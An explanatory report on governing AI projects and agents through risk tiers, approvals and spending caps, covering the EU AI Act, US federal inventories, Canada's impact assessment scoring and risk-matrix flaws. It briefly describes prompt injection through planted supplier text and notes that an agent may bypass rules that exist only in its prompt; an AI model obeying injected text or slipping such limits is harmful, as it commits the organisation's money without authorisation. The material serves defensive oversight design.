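# Risk tiers, approvals and spending caps for AI projects and autonomous agents

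## Why organisations sort AI projects by risk and limit what agents may do

An organisation that runs more than a handful of AI systems usually sorts them by the harm each could do, and requires closer checking and more senior approval as the possible harm rises. The unit it classifies is typically a use case, meaning one AI system put to one purpose in one setting. The setting matters because the same language model can summarise meeting notes for one department and screen job applicants for another, and a mistake about an applicant does far more harm than a mistake in the notes. A risk tier is a class of use cases that must meet the same oversight requirements. Proportional oversight is the general policy of increasing review, approval and monitoring with the harm a system could do.

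An AI system that acts on its own, for example by placing an order and paying for it, can do harm before anyone has looked, unlike one that only drafts letters for a person to send. Organisations therefore add limits for such systems in ordinary software outside the AI, such as narrow access rights and spending caps.

Sorting by risk predates today's AI. In April 2011, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) from two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, advised banks to match the rigour of their checks on financial models to each model's complexity and materiality, meaning roughly how much the bank stood to lose if the model failed. Regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the new text excludes generative and agentic AI, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Canada applied the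 idea to government in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), in effect since 1 April 2019. It requires an impact assessment before an automated decision system goes into production, and the result determines which further requirements apply. The European Union included the principle in its AI Act of 2024. *Recital 26*, part of the Act's preamble as listed by the European Commission, calls for rules that fit the intensity and scope of the risks. A 2026 amendment, covered in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, has since deferred the dates for high-risk systems. On 22 January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a voluntary guide for companies on AI agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version of the guide, dated 20 May, is the *Model AI Governance Framework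 for Agentic AI* (2026) from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

### What an agent is

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the term usually means an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps using software tools. IMDA breaks a simple agent into parts. The central part is a model, generally a language model, that interprets requests and works out what to do next. Instructions in ordinary language set the model's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools connect the model to other systems, so it can write to a file, update a database or make a payment.

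A chatbot may have a model, instructions and memory, just as an agent does. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, write that an agent differs because it works in a loop. Software picks out the actions that the model's output calls for, tools carry them out, and the results go back to the model, which produces the next action. The loop can run many times without a person reading anything in between, so a small error can grow. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that starts from an invented inventory figure and then reorders far too much or too little stock.

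How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on its action space, which is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do. This is separate from its autonomy, which is how far it decides and acts without a person's involvement. IMDA gives the example of two agents that help software engineers. One can search and read any file to find the cause of a fault, but cannot change files or reach outside systems. The other can browse the web, write code, run tests and deploy the result into live use. Both can work without asking anyone, so they may have much the same autonomy. But the worst the read-only agent can do directly is give a bad diagnosis or repeat something confidential from a file, while the deploying agent can break a service that customers are using. If the engineers insist on approving every step the deploying agent takes, they lower its autonomy without changing its action space.

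As an invented example of how this applies to money, a purchasing agent orders supplies for a company. It places 40 orders each working day, averaging $150, so it commits $6,000 a day. Its largest routine order is $900. The agent reads supplier web pages and emails, where outsiders can plant text that a language model may mistake for an instruction, which security specialists call prompt injection. The company can cancel most orders within 24 hours.

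### Tiers, approvals and hard limits

The company can keep such an agent in check with tiers, approvals and hard limits. A tier sets how much evidence the project's owners must produce, who reviews the project and how often they review it again. An approval leaves a decision to a named person. That person gives a launch approval once, before the system goes into use, and renews it after major changes. An action approval is consent to one particular action before the running agent takes it. A hard limit contains the damage when the model or a reviewer judges wrongly. Software outside the model enforces the limit, and the agent has no permission to change it.

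A spending cap is a hard limit on the money an agent can commit, per transaction or over a period. Permissions are also hard limits if software outside the model enforces them. Organisations usually set permissions by the principle of least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task needs.

Limits on an agent are more reliable when software enforces them than when they appear only in the agent's instructions. The company could add a line to the purchasing agent's instructions forbidding unusually large orders, which is easy and will often work. But the model processes that line along with everything else it reads, including supplier emails, and nothing outside the model enforces it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents, IMDA recommends system-level controls for human approval wherever possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that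 exists only in its prompt.

None of the three instruments can replace the others. Reviewers assign a tier before they have seen much of how the agent behaves in use, and a "high risk" label in a register will not stop a bad order. Action approval could stop one placed overnight if someone were awake to review it. Even in office hours, approving everything the purchasing agent does would mean 40 decisions a day, nearly all of them routine. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and warns of alert fatigue and automation bias, which MDDI describes as trusting a machine too much because it has worked well so far. An approver who has passed several hundred sound orders has little reason to check the next one closely.

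Unlike a human reviewer, a spending cap is not affected by fatigue, but it does not take into account what an order is for. Forty useless orders of $150 would pass under any daily cap high enough for the company's ordinary buying. Someone with the authority to set the cap must also judge how much loss the company can bear.

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* shows how one organisation combines risk tiers, human approval and limits on agents' access. The university wants every AI system classified as Low, Moderate or High risk before deployment, based on the sensitivity of its data, its capabilities, its exposure to outsiders and its autonomy. High-risk systems call for a data risk assessment, a yearly review and a tested kill switch. Separately from the tiers, Stanford advises its staff to require human approval when an agent spends money, deletes things or changes permissions, and to give agents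 only the access they need, a principle known as least privilege.

Because safeguards change how risky a use case is, risk managers distinguish between inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards are counted, and residual risk, which remains once they are in place. For the purchasing agent, inherent risk includes the chance that a doctored supplier page triggers a run of worthless orders. Caps and approvals make that loss smaller or less likely, and the remaining risk of loss is residual.

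If the company assigned tiers by residual risk alone, a project team could get a low tier by promising safeguards, and so avoid the review that would have tested whether they worked. Inherent risk is a safer guide to how closely reviewers should examine a project. Residual risk is what the person who approves the launch agrees to accept.

Some risk usually remains. The Federal Reserve and OCC said in 2011 that skilled modelling and thorough validation could not eliminate model risk, so they included limits on a model's use among the tools for managing it. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, links acceptable residual risk to a standard from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that standard, a firm keeps reducing a risk until the expense and effort of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit.

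### The case for proportional oversight, and the case against

Reviewers are scarce, and most systems do not need much of their time. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 use cases across 41 US agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Agencies rated only 445 (12.3%) "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Fully reviewing only those cases takes about an eighth of the work of fully reviewing them all. The government would struggle to staff the rest, because just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs it has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. These advertisements suggest that AI expertise is scarce, though they are a rough proxy for the supply of reviewers, since a good reviewer may be a lawyer or a nurse.

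Delay also does harm. Respondents to a federal request for comments complained about security authorisations that rest on an assessment at one point in time, with major changes typically triggering another assessment. Getting clearance just to collect public feedback can take six to nine months. Brookings points out that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches scale. For a tool that turns speech into meeting notes, a long wait could easily do more harm than the errors it prevents.

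People also bypass a process that is too slow for them, and undeclared tools get no review. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one reported shadow AI, meaning staff use of AI outside official controls. In a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted to using AI against their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Canale and Soulis attribute the older habit of installing unapproved software partly to business units needing tools faster than central IT can supply them.

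It is less clear to what extent lighter review would prevent this. Those Australian managers described unapproved use that continued after official tools arrived, and the one organisation that reported no such use credited early and comprehensive blocking. The managers were also describing people typing into public chatbots and did not mention agents. There is therefore good evidence that staff bypass controls, but weaker evidence that slow review is the main reason.

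One argument against matching checks to risk is that a system placed in too low a tier skips the checks that might have exposed the mistake, so the error tends to stay hidden until something breaks. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) covered 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. They classed most of their systems as "minimal risk", and the court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed to a possible motive, since a minimal-risk system does not have to satisfy all the requirements and the organisation that wants to use it does the rating. The court did not count how many ratings were wrong, and many of the low ones may well be right, because about two-thirds of the systems served internal processes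 with no direct effect on the public.

American records come closer to showing actual errors. Brookings found that two Department of Justice offices listed what appears to be the same use of PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, but only one rated it high-impact. In April 2026, when agencies had to bring high-impact systems into line with minimum safeguards or stop using them, several revised their public lists and some removed the high-impact label, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies had presumed another 110 use cases to be high-impact and then decided they were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test could be a loophole, because these systems usually inform a human decision and it is hard to say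 how much weight the human gave them.

Among the use cases that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 85% of those in the older high-risk categories kept a high-impact rating under the new test, while 32 lost it and eight others gained it. However, over 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Those safeguards may still have been in place, but assigning the correct tier does not guarantee that anyone does the work it requires.

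If agencies had placed just 3 in every 100 of the remaining 3,200 or so use cases in too low a tier, about 95 systems would be running without the scrutiny they needed. Yet reviewing everything to the same depth would be a poor remedy, because it would spread the same reviewers over eight times as many systems when the files on the most serious ones already have gaps. The objection is strongest when people rate their own projects. Irrgang's answer was outside oversight of the ratings, which keeps the tiers but takes the final decision away from people who benefit from a low rating. Giving every agent hard limits, whatever its tier, adds a second protection, because a purchasing agent in the wrong tier still cannot exceed its spending cap.

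## Registering projects and sorting them by type of use

An organisation must know that a project exists before it can put the project in a tier, so the first step is to compile a register of its AI use cases. US federal agencies publish some of the most detailed registers, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, requires most of them to compile an inventory every year.

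OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives each use case a number, a name, a responsible office and a contact address. The agency explains the problem the AI should solve, the expected benefit and what the system produces. It records whether it bought or built the system, who the vendor is, what data went into training or testing, and whether personal information is involved. It also states whether the use is high-impact. For a high-impact use in full operation, nine more fields cover matters such as testing and monitoring.

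Agencies must enter a use case in their inventory while they are still developing or buying it, so a reviewer can see it before launch. They keep a retired use case in the next year's inventory and may never reuse its number.

OMB's form suits systems that produce text or predictions better than it suits agents, because it has no fields for the tools an agent can use or the money it can commit. A company registering a purchasing agent would want both fields. Its entry might list the head of purchasing as the owner and reordering routine supplies as the purpose. It would also record how many orders the agent places, their usual size, and that the agent reads text from outsiders. A reviewer who knew only that the system "automates procurement" could not tell it from a tool that fills in order forms for a clerk to send.

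Purchased software often contains AI that nobody chose separately. OMB wants agencies to list AI whether it is standalone or part of another product, and whether their own staff or an outside firm built it. Taken literally, this would require entries even for word processors, so agencies may report 20 everyday uses collectively, including transcribing meetings, sorting email and drafting documents. Any high-impact use still needs its own entry. A company can ask vendors about AI before signing a contract, but vendors can also add AI to products the company already uses. Because there is no new purchase to prompt an entry in that case, whoever runs the register has to ask again.

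An employee may build an agent without buying anything. Someone who subscribes to a general-purpose assistant can connect it to a mailbox and a shopping account, and the company may learn of it only if that person reports it. Many will not, judging by how many employees already hide their use of AI. The company can find more of these agents by requiring a register number before it issues things an agent needs, such as a login, a database access key or a payment card. This would catch the purchasing agent, which needs an account to pay suppliers, but not an agent that runs under its builder's own login.

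The project team knows the work best, so it makes sense for the team to write the entry and for someone else to check the tier. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memorandum usually cited as M-25-21, made each federal agency's Chief AI Officer responsible for maintaining the inventory and tracking which uses are high-impact. A central office does not guarantee good entries. When GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies under earlier rules, it told 15 of them to add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance.

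### Choosing what to classify

A register could have one entry for each model, use case, deployment or group of agents. A register of models would be the shortest, since a company may run fifty projects on two or three models, but it would put all of a model's uses in one tier even if their risks differ. Separate entries for every deployment capture local differences, but they add paperwork and let two offices rate the same tool differently, as two Justice Department offices did with PATTERN, a tool for predicting reoffending.

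The use case is a workable compromise. OMB defines it as the specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. But this definition leaves project teams much room to decide where one use case ends and the next begins, and their choice can change the risk tier.

Suppose a company wants AI to help with hiring and registers three tools. The first turns CVs into a table. The second sorts the applications into folders by years of experience. The third offers interview slots to everyone in the folder a recruiter names, until the slots run out. Registered separately as a data converter, a filing aid and a calendar assistant, each tool looks harmless. Together they largely determine who gets an interview, and an applicant filed in the wrong folder never hears back.

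Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider must classify several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same rule applies to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A component can be excluded only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case. All three hiring tools would probably fail that test, but a tool that only finds a free meeting room for the interview should pass.

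A company can use the same rule in its own register. If it replaced the purchasing agent with one agent that picks suppliers and another that pays them, it should still keep one entry for both, because the company loses money when the second agent pays a bad supplier that the first one picked.

### The EU AI Act, step by step

The quickest way to assign a tier is to look up the type of use on a list, because nobody has to estimate how likely harm is or how much it would cost. The EU's AI Act works largely this way. The account of its high-risk category below follows the European Commission's draft guidelines, which were published on 19 May 2026 and, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, were open to comment until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

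The first step in classifying a system is to check whether it is an AI system, which roughly means that it infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A script that reorders paper whenever stock falls below ten boxes would probably not count.

The next check is against the prohibited uses in Article 5. Employers may not use AI to recognise their workers' emotions, for example, except for medical or safety reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Unusually for the Act, whether a general image generator is lawful can depend on its safeguards. It can fall under these bans if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable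 safeguards against it.

A system that isn't banned may still be high-risk in either of two ways. One is that the AI is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI that only improves convenience or performance.

The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk by this route only if its purpose matches a listed use, such as selecting job applicants or scoring a person's creditworthiness. Working in one of the eight areas is not enough. The list is exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it.

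The exact wording of an entry can decide whether a system is on the list. Several entries apply only to "natural persons", so the list covers a system that assesses consumers' credit but not one that assesses companies' credit from their balance sheets.

A system's risk category depends on the purpose its provider intends, which the European Commission infers from the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising as well as its technical documents. If a provider markets an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system is high-risk. Terms of service that forbid screening job applicants do not change this if the sales material shows the product screening them. Customers can also take on the provider's duties. A company that turns a general-purpose assistant that was not high-risk into a recruitment agent may become the provider of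 a high-risk system. This can apply to agents built by a company's own staff.

A provider cannot get a system out of Annex III simply by adding a human reviewer. It can, however, claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter
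- it does preparatory work for an assessment

The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but software that labels the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because that involves assessing the evidence. Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory work, while recommending an outcome for the applicant goes beyond preparatory work. A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work, can never qualify for the exemption.

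A provider that meets one condition for the exemption does not also have to show that its system poses little risk. The provider makes the assessment itself, but before launch it must write down its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database, although the 2026 amendments call for a shorter registration. National authorities can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Customers can check the database to see whether a product relies on the exemption before they buy it.

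Under Article 50, some systems, whether high-risk or not, have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Most systems outside both groups have no duties specific to their category, but the amended Act still expects every organisation that provides or uses AI to help its staff understand it.

The amendments also changed the timetable. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, except those for the duty to disclose AI interactions, which come from Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

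| Category | What puts a system there | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A use banned by Article 5 | Since 2 February 2025; since 2 December 2026 for the added bans |
| High-risk, Annex III | A listed use with no Article 6(3) exemption | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, products | A regulated product, or its safety component, that needs outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
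| Transparency | Dealing with people directly, or generating synthetic content | Since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for marking content from certain older generators |
| Everything else | None of the above | No duties specific to the category |

EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The postponement gives a company that rates its recruitment tool high-risk today about a year before the high-risk duties apply. It still needs the rating now, because a tool it buys this winter will probably be in use when those duties begin.

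### High-impact AI in the US government

M-25-21 combines a general definition of high-impact AI with a list. Under the definition, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in any of six areas: civil rights and privacy; access to things like education, housing, credit and jobs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; and strategic assets, including high-value property and classified information.

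The list has 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, assessing for law enforcement the risk that individuals pose, deciding who qualifies for federal benefits, and hiring or dismissing federal staff. Unlike Annex III, the list is open, so a use that is not on it is still high-impact if it meets the definition.

An "appropriate agency official" may decide that a use presumed to be high-impact does not qualify, and must then notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The memorandum does not require the Chief AI Officer to agree, but the Chief AI Officer can restore the high-impact rating at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each decision and its reasons, where the law allows. Vought also encourages agencies to leave decisions about risk to officials who answer for a project's results. These officials know the work well, but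 they have the same motive to give low risk ratings that Irrgang saw in the Dutch organisations.

The presumption also has a gap. It covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the 15 categories. An official who thinks a tool merely informs a decision could conclude that the presumption never applied and that no notification is needed. Yet elsewhere in the memorandum, Vought's discussion of risk includes AI that "merely informs" a decision.

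American and European officials would probably classify some systems differently. One example is software that advises a caseworker on whether to grant a benefit, when the caseworker also interviews the applicant. Human oversight alone does not determine the system's category under either scheme. In the EU, the system would very likely be high-risk, because a recommendation on an individual case rules out the exemption for preparatory work. A US agency could argue that the interview, rather than the software, is the principal basis for the decision, which is the loophole Friedler described.

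OMB published the latest inventory on 14 April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 use cases at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before. About half of them, 1,818, were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The 445 high-impact uses that Brookings counted come from this inventory.

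Not all of the growth comes from new AI. NASA's list grew by roughly 2,260% to 425 entries, which accounts for more than a fifth of the government-wide increase. When FedScoop asked whether better reporting or more use explained the growth, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings said it was "probably both and also NASA." The total leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the everyday uses that agencies report collectively. The 12.3% that agencies rated high-impact is therefore a share of the uses they chose or had to list individually, and the share of all federal AI use is presumably lower.

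### How consistently people apply lists

The evidence suggests that people applying the same list often reach different answers, at least in borderline cases. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, a 2023 study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 systems from company departments under the then-unfinished AI Act. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk but could not settle the remaining 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission's guidelines did not exist then, and their worked examples should resolve some of the doubtful cases. Still, a busy project manager is unlikely to do better than people who had set out to study the law.

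New York City leaves employers to decide for themselves whether its law on automated hiring tools covers them. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules limit these requirements to tools whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer that believes its recruiters give a tool's score less weight can conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything.

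Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover theirs. Neither researchers nor job applicants can tell these cases apart from outside, which is a serious weakness in any scheme where a low rating leaves no record. The EU partly addresses this by making providers register the systems they exempt under Article 6(3), but a provider that never considered its system to be on the list registers nothing.

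Trained reviewers can differ too. The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit of the city's enforcement re-examined 32 companies that the responsible city department had already reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases, though they did not prove that these were violations. Because two public bodies reached such different results on the same companies, a review that finds no problems is weak evidence of compliance.

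The phrases "principal basis" and "substantially assist" in the American and New York rules require someone to judge how far a person relied on a machine, which is hard to do. "Materially influence" in the EU Act requires much the same judgment. A company that writes its own list can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing facts that a reviewer can check. For example, a reviewer can check whether a tool's score appears on the recruiter's screen, but usually can't determine how much weight the recruiter gives it.

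### What lists miss, and where they put the purchasing agent

Lists are still a sensible place to start. A reviewer can apply one in minutes from a decent register entry, and a project team usually cannot get a lower tier by promising safeguards. Obvious cases, such as an AI that picks job candidates, need no debate.

New uses are harder to cover. The EU published its Act in July 2024, but its specific ban on tools for making fake nude images began to apply only this month, after legislators amended the law. The Commission has to review Annex III every year and can add to it without a new law, which should be faster. M-25-21's general definition can cover a new use immediately, but only if an official decides that it fits, which leads to the same arguments that a list was supposed to end.

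These lists are also weak on agents, because they sort systems mainly by purpose and give little weight to what the systems can do. M-25-21 covers AI with any degree of autonomy, but greater autonomy does not by itself raise a system's rating, and the memorandum does not mention AI agents. OMB's 20 everyday uses include finding and booking travel accommodation, so an agent that spends public money on hotel rooms can share a collective entry with software that edits text.

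If the company with the purchasing agent were in the EU, the agent would almost certainly fall outside the prohibited and high-risk categories. Nothing in Annex III covers buying supplies. The agent could become high-risk if the company also had it check suppliers' finances, because a sole trader is a natural person and Annex III covers assessing a natural person's creditworthiness. If the agent writes to suppliers' staff, the company may have to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI.

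M-25-21 would not apply to a private company, but it would apply to a federal agency running the same agent. None of the 15 categories presumed to be high-impact covers routine purchasing, and a $900 order of supplies would not count as a strategic asset. The agency would list the agent individually in its inventory and answer "no" to the high-impact question.

Both answers would be the same whether the agent could place $50,000 orders itself or only draft orders for a clerk to send. To catch that difference, the company needs to add a rule to its own list, such as one that keeps any system able to commit money without prior approval out of the lowest tier.

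## Scoring how much harm a project could do

To score a project, the team answers a fixed set of questions, each answer carries points, and the total determines the tier. Scoring is meant to capture differences that a list of high-risk uses misses, because a list puts every system that matches an entry in the same tier. For example, two systems that screen benefit claims get the same rating from a list even if one handles fifty claims a year and the other a million, or if one makes mistakes that take far longer to correct.

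Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires an impact assessment that uses a score of this kind, even for systems that only help officials decide. As updated on 28 May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk in six areas, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover, for example |
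|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, risk that someone exploits the system |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and economic interests, and how reversible they are |
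| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification |

The department's score is its points as a percentage of 169. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and 76% or more is Level IV (very high). A higher level means, for example, stricter peer review and more human involvement.

The points reflect officials' judgment. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets each question's points by weighing its significance against the other questions, and it has adjusted the scoring as it added new ones. An earlier version of the questionnaire had only 51 risk questions and 34 on safeguards, so a score of 45% from that version may not mean the same as 45% today. A score of 60% also doesn't imply twice as much expected harm as a score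 of 30%.

Adding up points also lets good answers in one area offset bad ones in another. A system with the worst answers on impact and the kind of decision, but no points elsewhere, would get 60 points, or 35.5%, and fall in Level II. That combination is unlikely, because a system that can seriously harm people usually handles personal data, which adds points. But the data area is worth slightly more than the impact area, and a company that copied the form might reasonably want to reverse that. Some scoring systems for agents avoid the offsetting problem by basing the rating on the highest single score.

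### Whether safeguards should lower the tier

Suppose a department's risk answers add up to 90 points. That is 53.3% of 169, so the project starts in Level III. The department gets credit for its safeguards only if it earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 or more. If it does, it deducts 15% from its risk score, leaving 76.5 points. That is 45.3% of 169, so the project drops to Level II.

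The same project would have stayed in Level III with 61 mitigation points. One point can therefore change the level, but a department gains nothing by raising its mitigation score from 10 to 61.

The deduction can lower a project by at most one level, but it affects the riskiest projects most because it is a percentage of the risk score. A Level IV project can drop to Level III if it scores no more than about 88%, which covers the bottom half of the Level IV range. Only the bottom third of Level III can drop to Level II, and only about the bottom seventh of Level II can drop to Level I. It would be safer to give the smallest deduction to the projects that could do the most harm.

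There is a reasonable case for giving some credit for safeguards, because it encourages departments to build them early and a good appeals process reduces the harm from a wrong decision. Some safeguards also target a project's specific risks. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model that helps employment insurance staff prioritise their work describes random manual checks of claims expected to lead to no change in benefits. Without those checks, an officer might never look at a claim that the model had wrongly passed over.

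A safeguard counts toward the total whether or not it addresses the project's particular risks. Consultations account for 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy for the other 67, so a department can reach 62 without consulting anyone. It can also use points for protecting privacy to offset the risk that someone wrongly loses a benefit, although better privacy does not help that person.

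The Secretariat limits how far a department can lower a project's level. Carrying out the measures the directive requires for Level III does not move a project to Level II. Only a new assessment with updated information can change the level. However, some of those measures may earn mitigation points in the new assessment, so a department could in principle reach a lower level that no longer requires them.

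If a department stops using personal data, its risk score falls without any deduction because its answers in the data area change. It then has no personal data to leak, whereas encrypted data could still leak if the encryption failed. A company could sensibly let a team lower its tier by removing data or functions, but count encryption, monitoring and similar safeguards only when deciding whether to launch.

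It could also record the scores from before and after safeguards are counted. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, wanted institutions to assess materiality at both points when it drafted AI guidelines in 2025, according to *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (Sanganeria, 2026). For the Canadian project above, an approver would see 53.3% and 45.3% side by side, and the gap would show how much the department was relying on its safeguards.

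### What happens when nobody knows the answer yet

Canadian departments complete the assessment at the beginning of the design phase, when they may not know what data the system will use or how much it will decide on its own. The Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but it can understate the project's risk when the question is about a risk.

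Unanswered questions can place a project a full level too low. Suppose a project's risk answers will eventually total 95 points, or 56.2%, with too few safeguards for a deduction. At the start, the team cannot answer questions that will later add 20 of those points. Its first assessment comes to 75 points, or 44.4%, so the team plans and budgets for a Level II system when it is building a Level III one.

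Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into production, to check that the results match what they built. They publish the second version as final. This should catch the error, but by then the department has spent most of the money and probably promised a launch date, so it has a strong reason to interpret ambiguous questions in its own favor.

Choosing the highest option instead could put most early projects in Level III or IV, because they have many unknowns, and the form would then no longer help anyone decide which projects need attention first. A company would do better to score the unknowns both ways. If the open questions in the example were worth up to 30 points, the team would report a range of 44% to 62%. Since that range crosses the boundary at 50%, the team should plan for Level III until it can rule that level out.

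### Likelihood-by-severity grids

Many organisations use a grid, usually called a risk matrix, which is much quicker than answering 106 questions. Likelihood runs along one side and severity along the other. The team picks a category on each side, and the cell where the two meet gives the rating. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that people used these grids in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, but that little rigorous research had tested whether they improved decisions.

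Cox's main criticism is a mathematical one, that a grid can rate the smaller of two risks higher. This can happen even in a very simple grid, where both scales run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A risk above 0.5 on both scales is rated high, a risk below 0.5 on both is rated low, and everything else is rated medium.

A risk with a likelihood of 0.55 and a severity of 0.55 lands in the grid's high cell. Its expected harm (likelihood multiplied by severity) is about 0.30. A risk with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 1.0 has an expected harm of 0.45, about 50% more, but it is rated only medium because its likelihood is just below the cutoff. A team that handles the highest-rated risks first would deal with the smaller risk before the one with the worst possible outcome.

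Very different risks can also share a rating, a problem Cox calls range compression. In this grid, the high cell covers expected harms from 0.25 to 1.0, and a medium rating covers those from almost zero to nearly 0.5.

Cox found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. It does not necessarily get the rest wrong. If risks are spread evenly over the simple grid above, one pair in eight has one risk rated high and one rated low, and the grid always puts those in the right order. Three pairs in eight get the same rating, so the grid does not rank them. In the remaining half, one risk is rated medium and the other high or low, and the grid usually puts them in the right order.

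Adding more cells to a grid helps less than one might hope. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains that a grid's ranking matches the ranking from the underlying numbers only under certain conditions. Cox's basic condition is only that every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The simple grid meets this condition and still misranks the two risks above. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which even a grid from an American military standard puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

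Risk grids work worst when common problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox warns that using a grid in such cases can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A purchasing agent's risks probably follow this pattern. Suppose it buys the wrong item once a week, wasting $150 on average, and once every two years a doctored supplier page makes it waste a full day's spending of $6,000. The small mistakes cost about $7,800 a year, and the rare one averages $3,000 a year. A grid that divides frequency at once a month and loss per incident at $1,000 would rate both risks as medium.

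Even those figures depend on someone being able to say how bad the rare event would be. A doctored page might cause one useless order or hundreds, and Cox points out that nobody can objectively put an uncertain consequence into a single severity category.

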